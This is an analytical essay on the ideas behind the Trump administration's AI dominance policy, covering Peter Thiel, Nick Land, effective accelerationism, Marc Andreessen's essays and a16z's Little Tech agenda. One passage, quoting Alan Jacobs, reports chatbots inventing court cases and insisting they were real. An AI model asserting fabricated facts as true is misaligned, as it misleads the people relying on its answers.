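# Intellectual roots of the Trump administration's AI dominance doctrine

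## The policy line and Peter Thiel's ideas and network, to 2022

Since January 2025, US policy has put leading the world in artificial intelligence, and above all staying ahead of China, before precautionary regulation. This AI dominance doctrine takes its name from the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), in which President Trump made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump also told officials to find and undo any agency actions under the Biden administration's 2023 AI order that stood in the way. The policy rests on the claims that AI is a race with China, that regulation is the main brake on American progress, and that private firms should lead. In the order, Trump credits American leadership largely to free markets and promises to remove barriers. The order does not mention China, but investors and politicians around Trump had argued for years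 that the US was in an AI race with China.

Most of them belong to the tech right, the investors, founders and writers in US technology who moved to the political right and mostly backed Trump in 2024. Many are venture capitalists, who raise money from pension funds, endowments and rich families and buy stakes in young companies. Most of these companies fail, so the investors hope that one or two will earn enough to cover the losses. The tech right often argues about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, and about existential risk, the risk that something, in this case advanced AI, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A common complaint among them about AI rules is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Because American states also pass AI laws,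 the fight over regulation is partly about preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws.

Peter Thiel, a German-born investor, co-founded the payments company PayPal, the data-analysis company Palantir and the venture firm Founders Fund, and invested early in Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI. His writings contain early versions of all three claims. But his writings do not add up to the doctrine, and in places they contradict it.

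### Stagnation since 1970

Thiel's best-known idea is that technological progress slowed sharply around 1970 and that computers have kept people from noticing. He set it out in a 2011 essay for National Review. The magazine Reason, in *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, picked out the inference on which the essay turns: real progress ought to make people richer, so if the economic numbers are poor, perhaps the progress has been poor too. Thiel then went to the numbers. Real wages had broadly stagnated since 1973, the year oil prices quadrupled, and he concluded that the gains from computers had roughly cancelled out against the failure to find cheaper energy. In a 2014 conversation with Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's journal, he contrasted four or five decades of rapid advance in "the world of bits" with slower going in "the world of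 atoms", such as energy, transport and medicine. (The slogan that everyone quotes, about wanting flying cars and getting 140 characters, is not strictly his. Bruce Gibney, a partner at Founders Fund, wrote the manifesto it comes from, as Virani (2013), in *Peter Thiel vs the science fiction masters*, pointed out.)

Thiel still holds the view. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he measures progress by how fast people travel, which peaked with Concorde, and by life expectancy, which is rising more slowly than it did earlier in the twentieth century. He adds that the world now produces about a hundred times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science were moving as fast as it did then, the average scientist would be 99 per cent less productive.

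Thiel is more cautious about what caused the slowdown, and calls his own answer, that there are too many explanations, a cop-out. One possibility is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. He prefers to think that the culture became fearful, and that science became bureaucratic and regulated because people realized after the atomic bomb that the same knowledge could help them or kill them. His main example is nuclear power. He says that India used transferred reactor technology to get the bomb in 1974, which alarmed the US government, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has spent almost fifty years preventing proliferation in the name of safety while approving basically no new designs. This account is questionable. Congress created the Commission in 1974 chiefly to separate the regulation of reactors from their promotion, and the Commission has since certified several new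 designs, most of which American utilities did not build. Still, this part of Thiel's thought is closest to the doctrine, because if fear of a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) could stifle nuclear power, it could also stifle AI.

The slowdown itself is real. Norsworthy, Kunze and Harper (1979), in *The Slowdown in Productivity Growth*, found that output per hour in American private business grew by 1 per cent a year from 1973 to 1978, about a third of the rate from 1948 to 1965. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009), the federal agency that keeps the figures, dates the slowdown from the early 1970s to 1995, with a recovery after that. Thiel's contrast between bits and atoms holds up as well. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the industries making information technology, only 2.5 per cent of postwar output, account for the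 bulk of growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. (Total factor productivity is the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.)

Recent data fit his claim of stagnation less well. Output per hour grew by 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019 and by 2.2 per cent a year from 2019 to the end of 2025, on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. The Bureau also estimates that growth in total factor productivity rose from 0.6 to 1.0 per cent a year. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the current trend in output per hour at 2.5 per cent, which would rival the good years from 1997 to 2005 if it lasted. Even at that rate, growth would be slower than in the postwar boom from the mid-1940s to the mid-1960s, but it is getting hard to call it stagnant.

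The economic historian Joel Mokyr doubts that such figures can settle the matter. Mokyr (2018) argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* that statisticians designed GDP for a "wheat-and-steel economy" and that it misses much of what digital technology, better medicine and better products do for people. Such statistics have always been imperfect, but Mokyr's case depends on the error growing, because a constant error could not explain a slowdown. Thiel suspects that people who fall back on things nobody can measure secretly agree with him that measurable progress is lacking. This reply works against appeals to happiness, but less well against Mokyr's example of LED lighting, which is a plain improvement in the world of atoms and easy to measure in watts. If the whole world switched to LEDs, lighting would need 85 per cent less power.

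Thiel's claim that regulation caused the stagnation is the weaker part of his thesis, and the doctrine depends on it. Growth would slow in much the same way if a country had used up its easy discoveries. Mokyr sees no technological reason for growth to slow but does worry about institutions, which gives Thiel some support. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a scholar's reply to the thesis, also grants that institutions have become rigid. It proposes realigning institutions and incentives, which could mean better rules as easily as fewer.

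### Democracy, monopoly and Google

If politics holds technology back, one response is to escape politics, as Thiel proposed in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the online journal Cato Unbound. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," he wrote, arguing that voters do not want free markets. He called the 1920s the last decade in which an American could be optimistic about politics. He blamed the change on the growing number of welfare recipients and on women gaining the vote, because he considered both groups hard for libertarians to win over. After an outcry, he added that he did not want to take the vote from anyone but had little hope that voting would make things better.

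He looked instead to technologies that might open up places beyond the reach of governments: the internet, outer space and floating settlements at sea. He also warned against believing that technology has a will of its own and will bring freedom by itself. He wrote that politics and technology were in "a deadly race" that a single person might decide.

The argument depends heavily on what "freedom" means. Electorates do often vote against freedom if it means low taxes and a small state, but the conflict Thiel describes mostly goes away if it includes having a say over the laws one lives under. In any case, he did not stay out of politics. In his speech to the 2016 Republican convention, which The Free Press reprinted, he recalled that "our government was once high-tech too" and backed Trump as the man to rebuild the country. By then he wanted the state to do something, though the dominance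 doctrine requires much more of it.

Thiel has been more consistent on business. *Zero to One* (2014), which he and Blake Masters based on Masters's notes from Thiel's Stanford course, defends monopoly in a passage that The Wall Street Journal ran as *Competition Is for Losers* (2014). Thiel compares American airlines with Google. In 2012 the airlines took in $160 billion but made only 37 cents per passenger trip, on an average one-way fare of $178. Google took in $50 billion and kept 21 per cent of it as profit. He argues that competition had eliminated the airlines' profits, and that a firm without profits cannot plan for the long term or fund ambitious research.

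Thiel uses "monopoly" to mean a firm so good that no other offers a close substitute, and he excludes firms that depend on illegal bullying or government favour. He concedes that a monopolist in an unchanging world just collects rent, but argues that in a changing world new monopolies keep displacing old ones. His examples are Microsoft's software, which overtook IBM's hardware, and Apple's phones, which then cut into Microsoft's position.

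The obvious objection is that travellers did very well out of the competition that held airlines' profits to 37 cents per passenger trip. Thiel mentions that AT&T lost its hold on the telephone but leaves out that the government broke the company up in 1984. IBM and Microsoft also spent years fighting antitrust cases. Because the state has intervened so often, it is hard to know how far old monopolies fall by themselves.

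In that essay, Thiel held up Google as a model and wrote that a firm so free of competition could afford to take ethics seriously. Five years later, he was appalled when Google's employees did so. In a July 2019 speech, part of which Gruber (2019) transcribed, he asked whether Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the company and accused it of a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with China's military and not with America's. Gruber wrote that he did not know whether the accusations had merit.

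Thiel (2019) makes the case more carefully in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, an opinion piece for The New York Times, which begins by claiming that AI is a military technology. Ordinary image recognition and data analysis are already useful to any army, so his case does not depend on AGI, and he thought it was no clearer after nine years that DeepMind was approaching it. Under the Chinese ruling party's principle of "civil-military fusion", he says, all research done in China must be shared with the army. Google opened an AI lab in Beijing in 2017. The next year, after a staff revolt, it announced that it would give up Project Maven, its AI contract with the Pentagon. Thiel's conclusion is that Google was helping a rival's military while refusing to help that of the United States.

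Thiel is right about the lab and the contract, but he overstates the legal obligation. The party's constitution adopts fusion as a national strategy but does not itself oblige every laboratory to hand over its work. Most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that a foreign firm in China cannot be sure whom it is working for, and he quotes the former defence secretary Ash Carter making it. Thiel also had interests of his own. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, and Gizmodo complained that the Times had not disclosed his seat on the board of Facebook, a competitor of Google.

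This piece anticipates almost all of the doctrine's claim about China. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that private firms should lead, because Thiel's complaint is that a private firm that was left to lead went to Beijing.

### The Antichrist and world government

In later talks, Thiel gave another reason to distrust people who worry about existential risk. On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2024), he discussed political theology, including the *katechon*, the force that holds back the Antichrist in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. In 2025 he gave a series of lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco.

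As the Catholic Herald (2026) explains the reasoning, new technology keeps power divided among several states. If people become afraid of technology and stop making it, that division breaks down and the world ends up under a single ruler. The Antichrist in this account is hostile to technology and promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel told The Harvard Salient that environmentalism has the same appeal. By this argument, fear of AI is itself dangerous, because someone who thinks AI could end humanity will want controls that no country can escape, and a body strong enough to enforce them would be close to a world government.

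Thiel told the Salient that nuclear war would be catastrophic, but he argues that the measures taken to prevent such dangers may also be catastrophic. Anyone proposing worldwide surveillance of computing should have an answer to that, whether or not they share his theology. But most AI safety proposals are far less sweeping. A country can require tests before a model's release without any world body, and governments have signed treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer while remaining separate. Treating every call for caution as a step towards tyranny makes it impossible to distinguish a mild rule from a dangerous one. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* is harsher. It traces the lectures to Carl Schmitt, a legal theorist of National Socialism, and compares Thiel's effort to position the United States against its rivals with Schmitt's obsession with constructing an enemy.

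The policy also fits awkwardly with the view that safety from tyranny depends on several powers keeping each other in check, since it seeks "global AI dominance" for one of them.

### The network

Thiel's ideas could reach government through people he knew, hired and funded. David Sacks was PayPal's first chief operating officer. In the mid-1990s he and Thiel wrote *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on affirmative action and other university policies that Sacks later said embarrassed him, according to *Who Has JD Vance’s Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way. Michael Kratsios, usually described as Thiel's former chief of staff, was chief technology adviser in the first Trump White House and then a managing director at Scale AI, which Thiel had funded. The New York Review of Books calls him a Thiel protégé. Both men took office under Trump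 in 2025, Sacks as special adviser for AI and crypto and Kratsios as science adviser. The January 2025 order put the holders of these two posts and a third official in charge of writing the administration's AI plan.

JD Vance's connection is the longest. He met Thiel in 2011 as a law student, when Thiel spoke at Yale about technological stagnation. Vance lived in the San Francisco area from 2015 to 2017, working first at a biotech company and then at Mithril Capital, a venture firm Thiel co-founded. In 2020 he co-founded his own firm, Narya Capital, in Cincinnati, with money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Thiel introduced him to Sacks in 2021 and, according to press accounts, took him to Mar-a-Lago that year to meet Trump, whom Vance had once attacked. Thiel gave $15 million and Sacks $1 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate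 campaign in Ohio. Vance won, but Trump had also endorsed him shortly before the primary, so nobody can say how much the money contributed to the victory.

All this is good evidence of access, hiring and funding, but much weaker evidence that Vance shares Thiel's beliefs. Schmidt also invested in Narya, yet Vance later called for the break-up of Google. Vance has also praised Lina Khan, who brought antitrust cases against the largest technology companies as chair of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. That praise is hard to reconcile with *Zero to One*. Third Way thinks that Vance and Thiel share a real conviction that the giants obstruct innovation, while the New York Review of Books puts more weight on Vance's complaint that Google is a progressive company. Both may be true. Vance has moved further from Thiel's libertarianism on labour. In 2023, as a senator, he visited striking car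 workers on a picket line in Ohio, although he opposed the unions' main bill on the right to organise.

Thiel's own views on AI and Trump are more mixed than his place in the network suggests. A Third Way memo groups him with Andreessen as a believer in AI's unparalleled benefits, but it also quotes his remark that "crypto is libertarian; AI is communist", meaning that AI favours central control. He was Trump's most prominent backer in technology in 2016, but when The New York Review of Books surveyed Trump's Silicon Valley donors during the 2024 campaign, he had given the campaign nothing. In 2023 he told The Atlantic that Trump's first administration was "crazier" and "more dangerous" than he had expected.

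## Accelerationism and Andreessen's two essays, 2022 to 2023

Thiel warned in 2009 against believing that technology has a will of its own. The English philosopher Nick Land had argued since the early 1990s that capitalism has something close to a will. Land is the best-known accelerationist, someone who thinks technological and market change should go faster. Accelerationists have never agreed on whether faster change would be good for people.

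Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and each round makes the next one bigger. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. Land thinks the capitalist loop has no purpose except its own growth, because nothing in it refers to anything outside it. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recounts that in 1993 he described capitalism more luridly, as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of human resources. The New World quotes a line he wrote a year later, "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

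Other accelerationists had political aims. Karl Marx said in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the revolution, and in 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called for faster technological development without capitalism. Land replies that anything that keeps speeding up society is capital by definition, which means no evidence could count against him. His view is also hard to turn into advice, because he thinks the time for deciding anything is running out.

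### From physics to free markets

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that favours the fastest possible development of AI and opposes central control of it. It grew out of late-night audio chats on Twitter among a few pseudonymous users, many of them engineers who were unhappy at large technology companies. One of them, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022 in a post he later admitted was partly a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis. In December 2023, Forbes revealed against his will that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a mocking play on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and worry a great deal about existential risk from AI.

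In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), Beff tries to derive the movement's politics from physics. He starts with the biophysicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, in which matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and release it as heat. Beff concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures full of matter that does this well. Living things do it well, and more copies of them do it even better, which is how he explains evolution. He treats intelligence as the same process on a shorter timescale, since an animal that can spot patterns finds food without waiting generations to evolve.

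Companies and states, in this scheme, are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, which makes it a form of intelligence, an idea Beff credits to Land in a footnote. Such a system adapts fastest when it has many variants to select from. Regulators reduce that variety, and they rely on crude models of an economy that nobody can observe in full. On this view, governments should let markets find the uses of a new technology such as AI. The aim is to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilizations that use ever more energy. Beff adds that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the minds that spread to the stars may well be machines.

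The physics supports a weaker claim than this. The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem by Gavin Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of its reverse. The ratio is e^(W/kT), where W is the energy dissipated, T the temperature and k a constant, so a process that gives off a lot of heat is very unlikely to run in reverse. Ranking two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each one.

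Nobody can derive what to want from physics, even if the physics is perfect. A reader commenting on Beff's post illustrated this by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat very efficiently, but nobody considers that a reason to start one. Beff could drop the "will of the universe" and say only that he values intelligence and wants more of it, as he does in places. That position is coherent, but someone who cares more about human beings can reject it without getting thermodynamics wrong.

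Beff's case for variety rests on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In Beff's version, the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Fisher proved something narrower, which Grafen (2020) states exactly in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*: the part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. Fisher had a separate term for the deterioration of the environment, and *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes him saying that it can cancel the gains from selection. *The purpose of adaptation* describes a population in which selfish individuals do better than the rest, so selfishness spreads and everyone ends up worse off.

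The same thing can happen with firms. Suppose half of a market consists of careful firms that each earn 7, and half of careless firms that each earn 9 because they skip costly precautions. The average is 8. If firms grow in proportion to their earnings, the careless share rises from 50 to 56.25 per cent, which lifts the average to 8.125. That gain of 0.125 is the variance (1) divided by the mean (8), as Fisher's theorem requires when generations are separate. But if every percentage point the careless firms gain also costs each firm 0.06 in damage, the average loses 0.375 and falls to 7.75, even though selection has worked exactly as Fisher described.

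The evolutionary analogy has some merit, and economists use it too, among them Metcalfe (1994) in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*. But a firm's "fitness" means its growth, which only sometimes matches its usefulness to people. Selection also depends on failures disappearing while the rest survive. This works for restaurants, but much less well for a technology whose worst failure might destroy everyone else too.

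Beff's conclusion has better support from an older, non-biological argument that the people who build and use a technology know things about it that officials do not. He gave an example in a Twitter conversation in March 2023, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). During the pandemic, he said, American states tried different policies and learned from each other, while China committed to one. The states probably did learn more that way, but the virus crossed state lines, so each state's policy also affected people in neighbouring states.

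### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Marc Andreessen took part in that conversation. He co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s and later, with Ben Horowitz, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups. He called himself an un-ironic accelerationist and said, much as Thiel had, that the main problem since the 1970s was stagnation. Later that month more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reported that Andreessen thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He wrote a 7,000-word reply.

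Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, considers the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality and help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and thinks that existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He calls the first a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that "it doesn't have goals" because it is no more alive than a toaster.

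The argument for existential risk needs only a system that is good at steering reliably towards some result, whether or not it is alive or wants anything. A chess program is not alive, and it still picks moves to beat its opponent. Andreessen's claim that people control AI is also a prediction, and not obviously a safe one. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, points out that nobody designed chatbots to invent court cases and insist that the cases were real. He also notices that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" in his opening pages but treats it as merely code when he discusses its dangers.

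Andreessen's argument is stronger when he asks what would falsify the fear of extinction and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. People calling for a pause in 2023 often had no good answer. But one cannot test for a catastrophe by waiting for it, and Andreessen gives no test for his own claim that it will never come.

The most influential part of the essay is probably its account of who wants regulation. Economists have long used the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for the two groups that gained from Prohibition in the 1920s. Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers got rich because legal sellers had disappeared. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out startups and open-source competitors, whose software anyone can use and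 change. He says that the bootleggers usually win and that the result is regulatory capture. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with "too big to fail" banks but left them bigger.

He has a point. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to require licences for the most capable models, and a company with a large legal department can get a licence more easily. Asparouhova also suspects that the big laboratories' caution was partly strategic. But the banking example is weak, because several of the biggest American banks took over failing rivals in 2008, two years before the Act, and regulators have since made them hold more capital.

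Andreessen invests in AI startups and stands to gain from light regulation, just as a large laboratory may gain from heavy regulation, so if a financial interest discredits one side, it discredits both. He extends the charge to people paid to study AI risk, calling them probable bootleggers. Jacobs followed one of his links and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits along with their concerns. A rule that helps a large firm might still prevent an accident, and Andreessen himself says that exposing motives is not enough and that arguments should be judged on their merits.

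### The race with China

Andreessen ends the essay with a danger he does take seriously. He writes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the United States and its allies do not. He proposes the strategy he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War: "We win, they lose." He argues that companies of every size should build as fast as they can, that open-source developers should face no barriers, and that the West should use the full power of its companies, scientists and governments to make its own AI dominant, eventually inside China too.

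Andreessen used the phrase "global AI dominance" nineteen months before it appeared in Trump's 2025 order. Trump's staff could have arrived at it independently, since the words are ordinary and Trump had been promising American "energy dominance" since 2017. Evidence of borrowing would have to come from drafts of the order or from someone who worked on it. Either way, Andreessen, an investor close to the tech right, had combined the main elements of the doctrine by June 2023: the race, the suspicion of regulation and the trust in private firms.

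Andreessen also knew how well the China argument worked. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reports his account of two conversations with the same official in Washington. In the first, the official wants to damage the technology companies, but in the second, after someone mentions China, the official wants them to win. The argument was therefore useful to Andreessen as an AI investor, though that does not mean he was insincere in making it.

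Andreessen's picture of China is one-sided. He writes that its leaders see AI as a means of controlling the population, "full stop", but the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which he links to in translation, also sets targets for the growth of the industry. People can worry about Chinese surveillance, and about its export to other governments, without believing that China wants AI only for control.

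### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), appeared in October 2023 and reads more like a creed, with 113 uses of "We believe" (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen argues that societies need growth because those that stop growing start fighting over what they have. Growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and technology is the only lasting source because birth rates are falling and resources are limited. (He wrongly adds that the world's population may already be shrinking. The United Nations expects it to grow into the 2080s.) He thinks markets direct technology best, and draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that prices bring it together as no planner can. He says AI will speed up technological progress and growth,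 and prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. Slowing AI down would therefore cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

Andreessen has a serious point, though "murder" is too strong a word because murder requires intent. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, there will be an inquiry, but hardly anyone notices the people who die waiting for a drug that works. Regulators therefore have reason to be too slow, and anyone proposing to delay AI ought to count the people it might have saved. The count also has to include those who would die from AI released too early, a number Andreessen never estimates. The harm from a delay also depends on what is delayed, since a pause in training the largest general models need not hold up a program that reads X-rays.

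Andreessen then names his enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people. They include existential risk, sustainability, trust and safety (the technology companies' term for policing harmful content), tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that one should hold back until something looks safe. He considers them part of a sixty-year campaign of demoralization and says many of the ideas come from communism. The list is too broad to be much use. The strictest form of the precautionary principle does defeat itself, since banning a technology is also risky, but banks and airlines manage risk every day, and venture capitalists do a good deal of it too. The list also includes monopolies, which are Thiel's favourite kind of company.

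Andreessen gives a list of "patron saints" in place of footnotes. It includes Land, Hayek, @BasedBeffJezos, Joel Mokyr and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. It also includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist poet who glorified machines and war and helped write the Fascist manifesto in 1919. Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's Futurist manifesto, describing technology as "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Critics understandably seized on this, but the people on the list disagree too much for anyone to follow them all. Hayek thought that rules on poisons and working hours were compatible with a free market.

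### The 50:1 ratio

The manifesto's most precise claim draws on the work of the economist William Nordhaus, another of its saints. Andreessen writes that inventors capture only about 2 per cent of the value of a technology and the other 98 per cent goes to society, so innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

The figure comes from Nordhaus (2004), *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which used data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals copy them. Over the innovation's whole life, they keep 2.2 per cent, with a range from 1.3 to 3.3, so the ratio of everyone else's share to theirs could be anything from about 29:1 to 76:1. He counted only profits above a normal return on investment. The estimate is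 also an average for the whole economy, and he notes that drug companies seem to keep much more.

Nordhaus measured the gain as the fall in production costs. His calculation leaves out harm to people who neither make nor buy the product, and any disaster that has not happened yet. The table shows why these omissions matter, using a hypothetical technology that saves $100 billion.

| | No harm | Pollution costing others $150 billion | 1 per cent chance of a $20 trillion disaster |
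|---|---|---|---|
| Innovator keeps | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Customers gain | $98 billion | $98 billion | $98 billion |
| Expected harm | $0 | $150 billion | $200 billion |
| Ratio of customers' gain to innovator's | 49:1 | 49:1 | 49:1 |
| Net result for society | +$100 billion | −$50 billion | −$100 billion |

The ratio is the same in every column because it measures only how the innovator and the customers divide the gain. The first column supports Andreessen's argument, since a firm that keeps only $2 billion out of $100 billion will do less research than would be best for society. In the other two columns, the firm still earns $2 billion, so it has reason to go ahead unless the law makes it pay for the harm. Nordhaus won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, the textbook case of harm to third parties.

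### Whom the machine serves

Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine", meaning markets and technology driving each other's growth, and then writes that the machine "works for us". Land thinks nearly the opposite, and Andreessen knew this. In the March conversation, he had summarized Land's view as saying that the machine has its own goals and mankind is its slave.

His reason for the change is economic. Competition lowers prices and raises wages, and firms have to please their customers, so growth ends up serving people. This has been broadly true for two centuries, but it depends on people having something to sell. Andreessen is confident that they always will because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. The principle implies that people would still have work worth trading, but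 not that the work would pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but most were no longer worth the cost of feeding. If AI reduced the value of human labour in the same way, Land's description of mankind as a temporary host would fit better than Andreessen's.

The e/acc founders are somewhere between the two. Beff and his co-founder, who posts as Bayeslord, have repeatedly said that they support work to align AI with human welfare, according to The New Atlantis. That is hard to reconcile with having no allegiance to biological life, unless one expects the machines to share the goals of the people they replace.

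Andreessen is also inconsistent about nations. In the manifesto he calls technology "universalist" and says that anyone with a good attitude and a cheap laptop can contribute, whatever their nationality. In the June essay he wants one bloc to win and the other to lose. He might answer that anyone can contribute but liberal democracies should lead, and a passage in the manifesto about a strong America supports that reading. The inconsistency is greater with open-source AI, which he wants to spread without any barriers, because Chinese engineers can download it as easily as anyone else. Perhaps he expects them to depend on American models, but they could just as well use the code to build better ones of their own.

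Many critics have attacked the motives behind these ideas. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the writer Molly White calls e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" on what Silicon Valley wanted to do anyway. Mother Jones quotes Beff saying that money given to charity is a waste and that people should invest it in startups. These are fair reasons for suspicion, but a self-interested person can still be right, which is also the weakness of the argument about bootleggers. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) makes the more substantial charge that e/acc puts human dignity below a technological process it presents as inevitable. This is true of Land and of much of Beff's notes, but less true of Andreessen, who would have no reason to write manifestos if he thought nobody could stop that process.

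Asparouhova offers the best defence of e/acc, which she sees as an overdue correction in mood after years in which engineers had learned to be ashamed of their work. She argues that technologists have usually been the first to see what an invention could do, and that with AI some of them were worrying "before any demonstrable harm has been done". She is right that an industry needs people who want to build things. But the people who build a technology may also be the first to see its dangers, and it is better to act on some dangers before they cause demonstrable harm.

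Asparouhova hopes the new mood will produce what Thiel called definite optimists, people with a concrete plan for the future, but she concedes that e/acc has no such plan. She approvingly quotes one of its followers, who tells people to build something hard and adds that "existence will take care of the rest", which sounds a lot like the vague optimism Thiel complained about. Andreessen did have a plan, and in 2024 he and Horowitz made it more specific under the name Little Tech.

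## Little Tech, Situational Awareness and the turn to Trump, 2024

On 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz declared in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to technology startups, which they call Little Tech to distinguish them from the established giants. They argue that America led the twentieth century in technology, economic strength and military power, and that the three reinforce one another. Technology drives growth and equips the armed forces, growth pays for research and weapons, and the armed forces protect the country where the technology is invented. They call startups the "vanguard" of American technology, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX, but say that startups that become dominant seek regulatory capture to keep newcomers out. On this view, anything that hurts startups also weakens the economy and the military, so startup policy is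 a matter of national security.

They say regulators used investigations and threats to hobble crypto companies and were starting to treat AI the same way. They also accuse regulators of pressing banks to drop startups the regulators disliked and of stopping large companies from buying startups. They object to a proposed tax on unrealized gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold), which they say would "absolutely kill" startups and venture capital. They want more nuclear power, automated factories, new defence companies and more skilled immigration. They also want the government to help American technology companies abroad against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU".

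The complaint about the tax is exaggerated. Biden had proposed a minimum tax of 25 per cent, counting unrealized gains, on people worth more than $100 million. A founder whose shares rose by $200 million could owe $50 million without selling any, but people whose wealth was mostly in assets they could not easily sell could have deferred the tax on those assets for a charge. Few founders are worth $100 million, though some venture capitalists are.

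The national security argument depends on the claim that startups lead American technology, which is only partly true. Andreessen and Horowitz also credit universities, government research and corporate laboratories. A NASA contract rescued SpaceX in 2008, and by 2024 OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. "Little" is also a flexible word, since in May 2024 a16z joined other investors in putting $6 billion into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

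Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, sees the agenda as a venture capitalist's wish list. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024), he argues that a16z wants crypto and AI left alone because it has invested in both, and that it is not really libertarian because it also wants the government as a customer. He says the firm opposes the tech giants only until one of them offers to buy a company it owns. The firm's spending fits his account. It had put nearly $50 million into political action committees, most of it into Fairshake, the crypto industry's committee. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat.

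The best reply to Karpf is that regulation costs startups a larger share of their budgets than it costs big companies. A rule that requires $2 million in legal work from every company would use up a fifth of a startup's $10 million budget but a tiny fraction of Google's. People also start and fund companies partly in the hope of selling them, so blocking sales could mean fewer startups. This answers Karpf only in part, because if the giants can buy every promising rival, as Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, nobody will be left to challenge them. But most of Karpf's own examples are companies that misled customers about their AI, and a rule against fraud is very different from a rule about who may train a model.

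### Aschenbrenner's argument

A month earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had started from the same rivalry with China but reached almost the opposite conclusion about the state. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He says he was fired for writing a memo that called the company's security inadequate, which OpenAI denies. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicts that such systems, which he calls superintelligence, will exist by the end of the decade.

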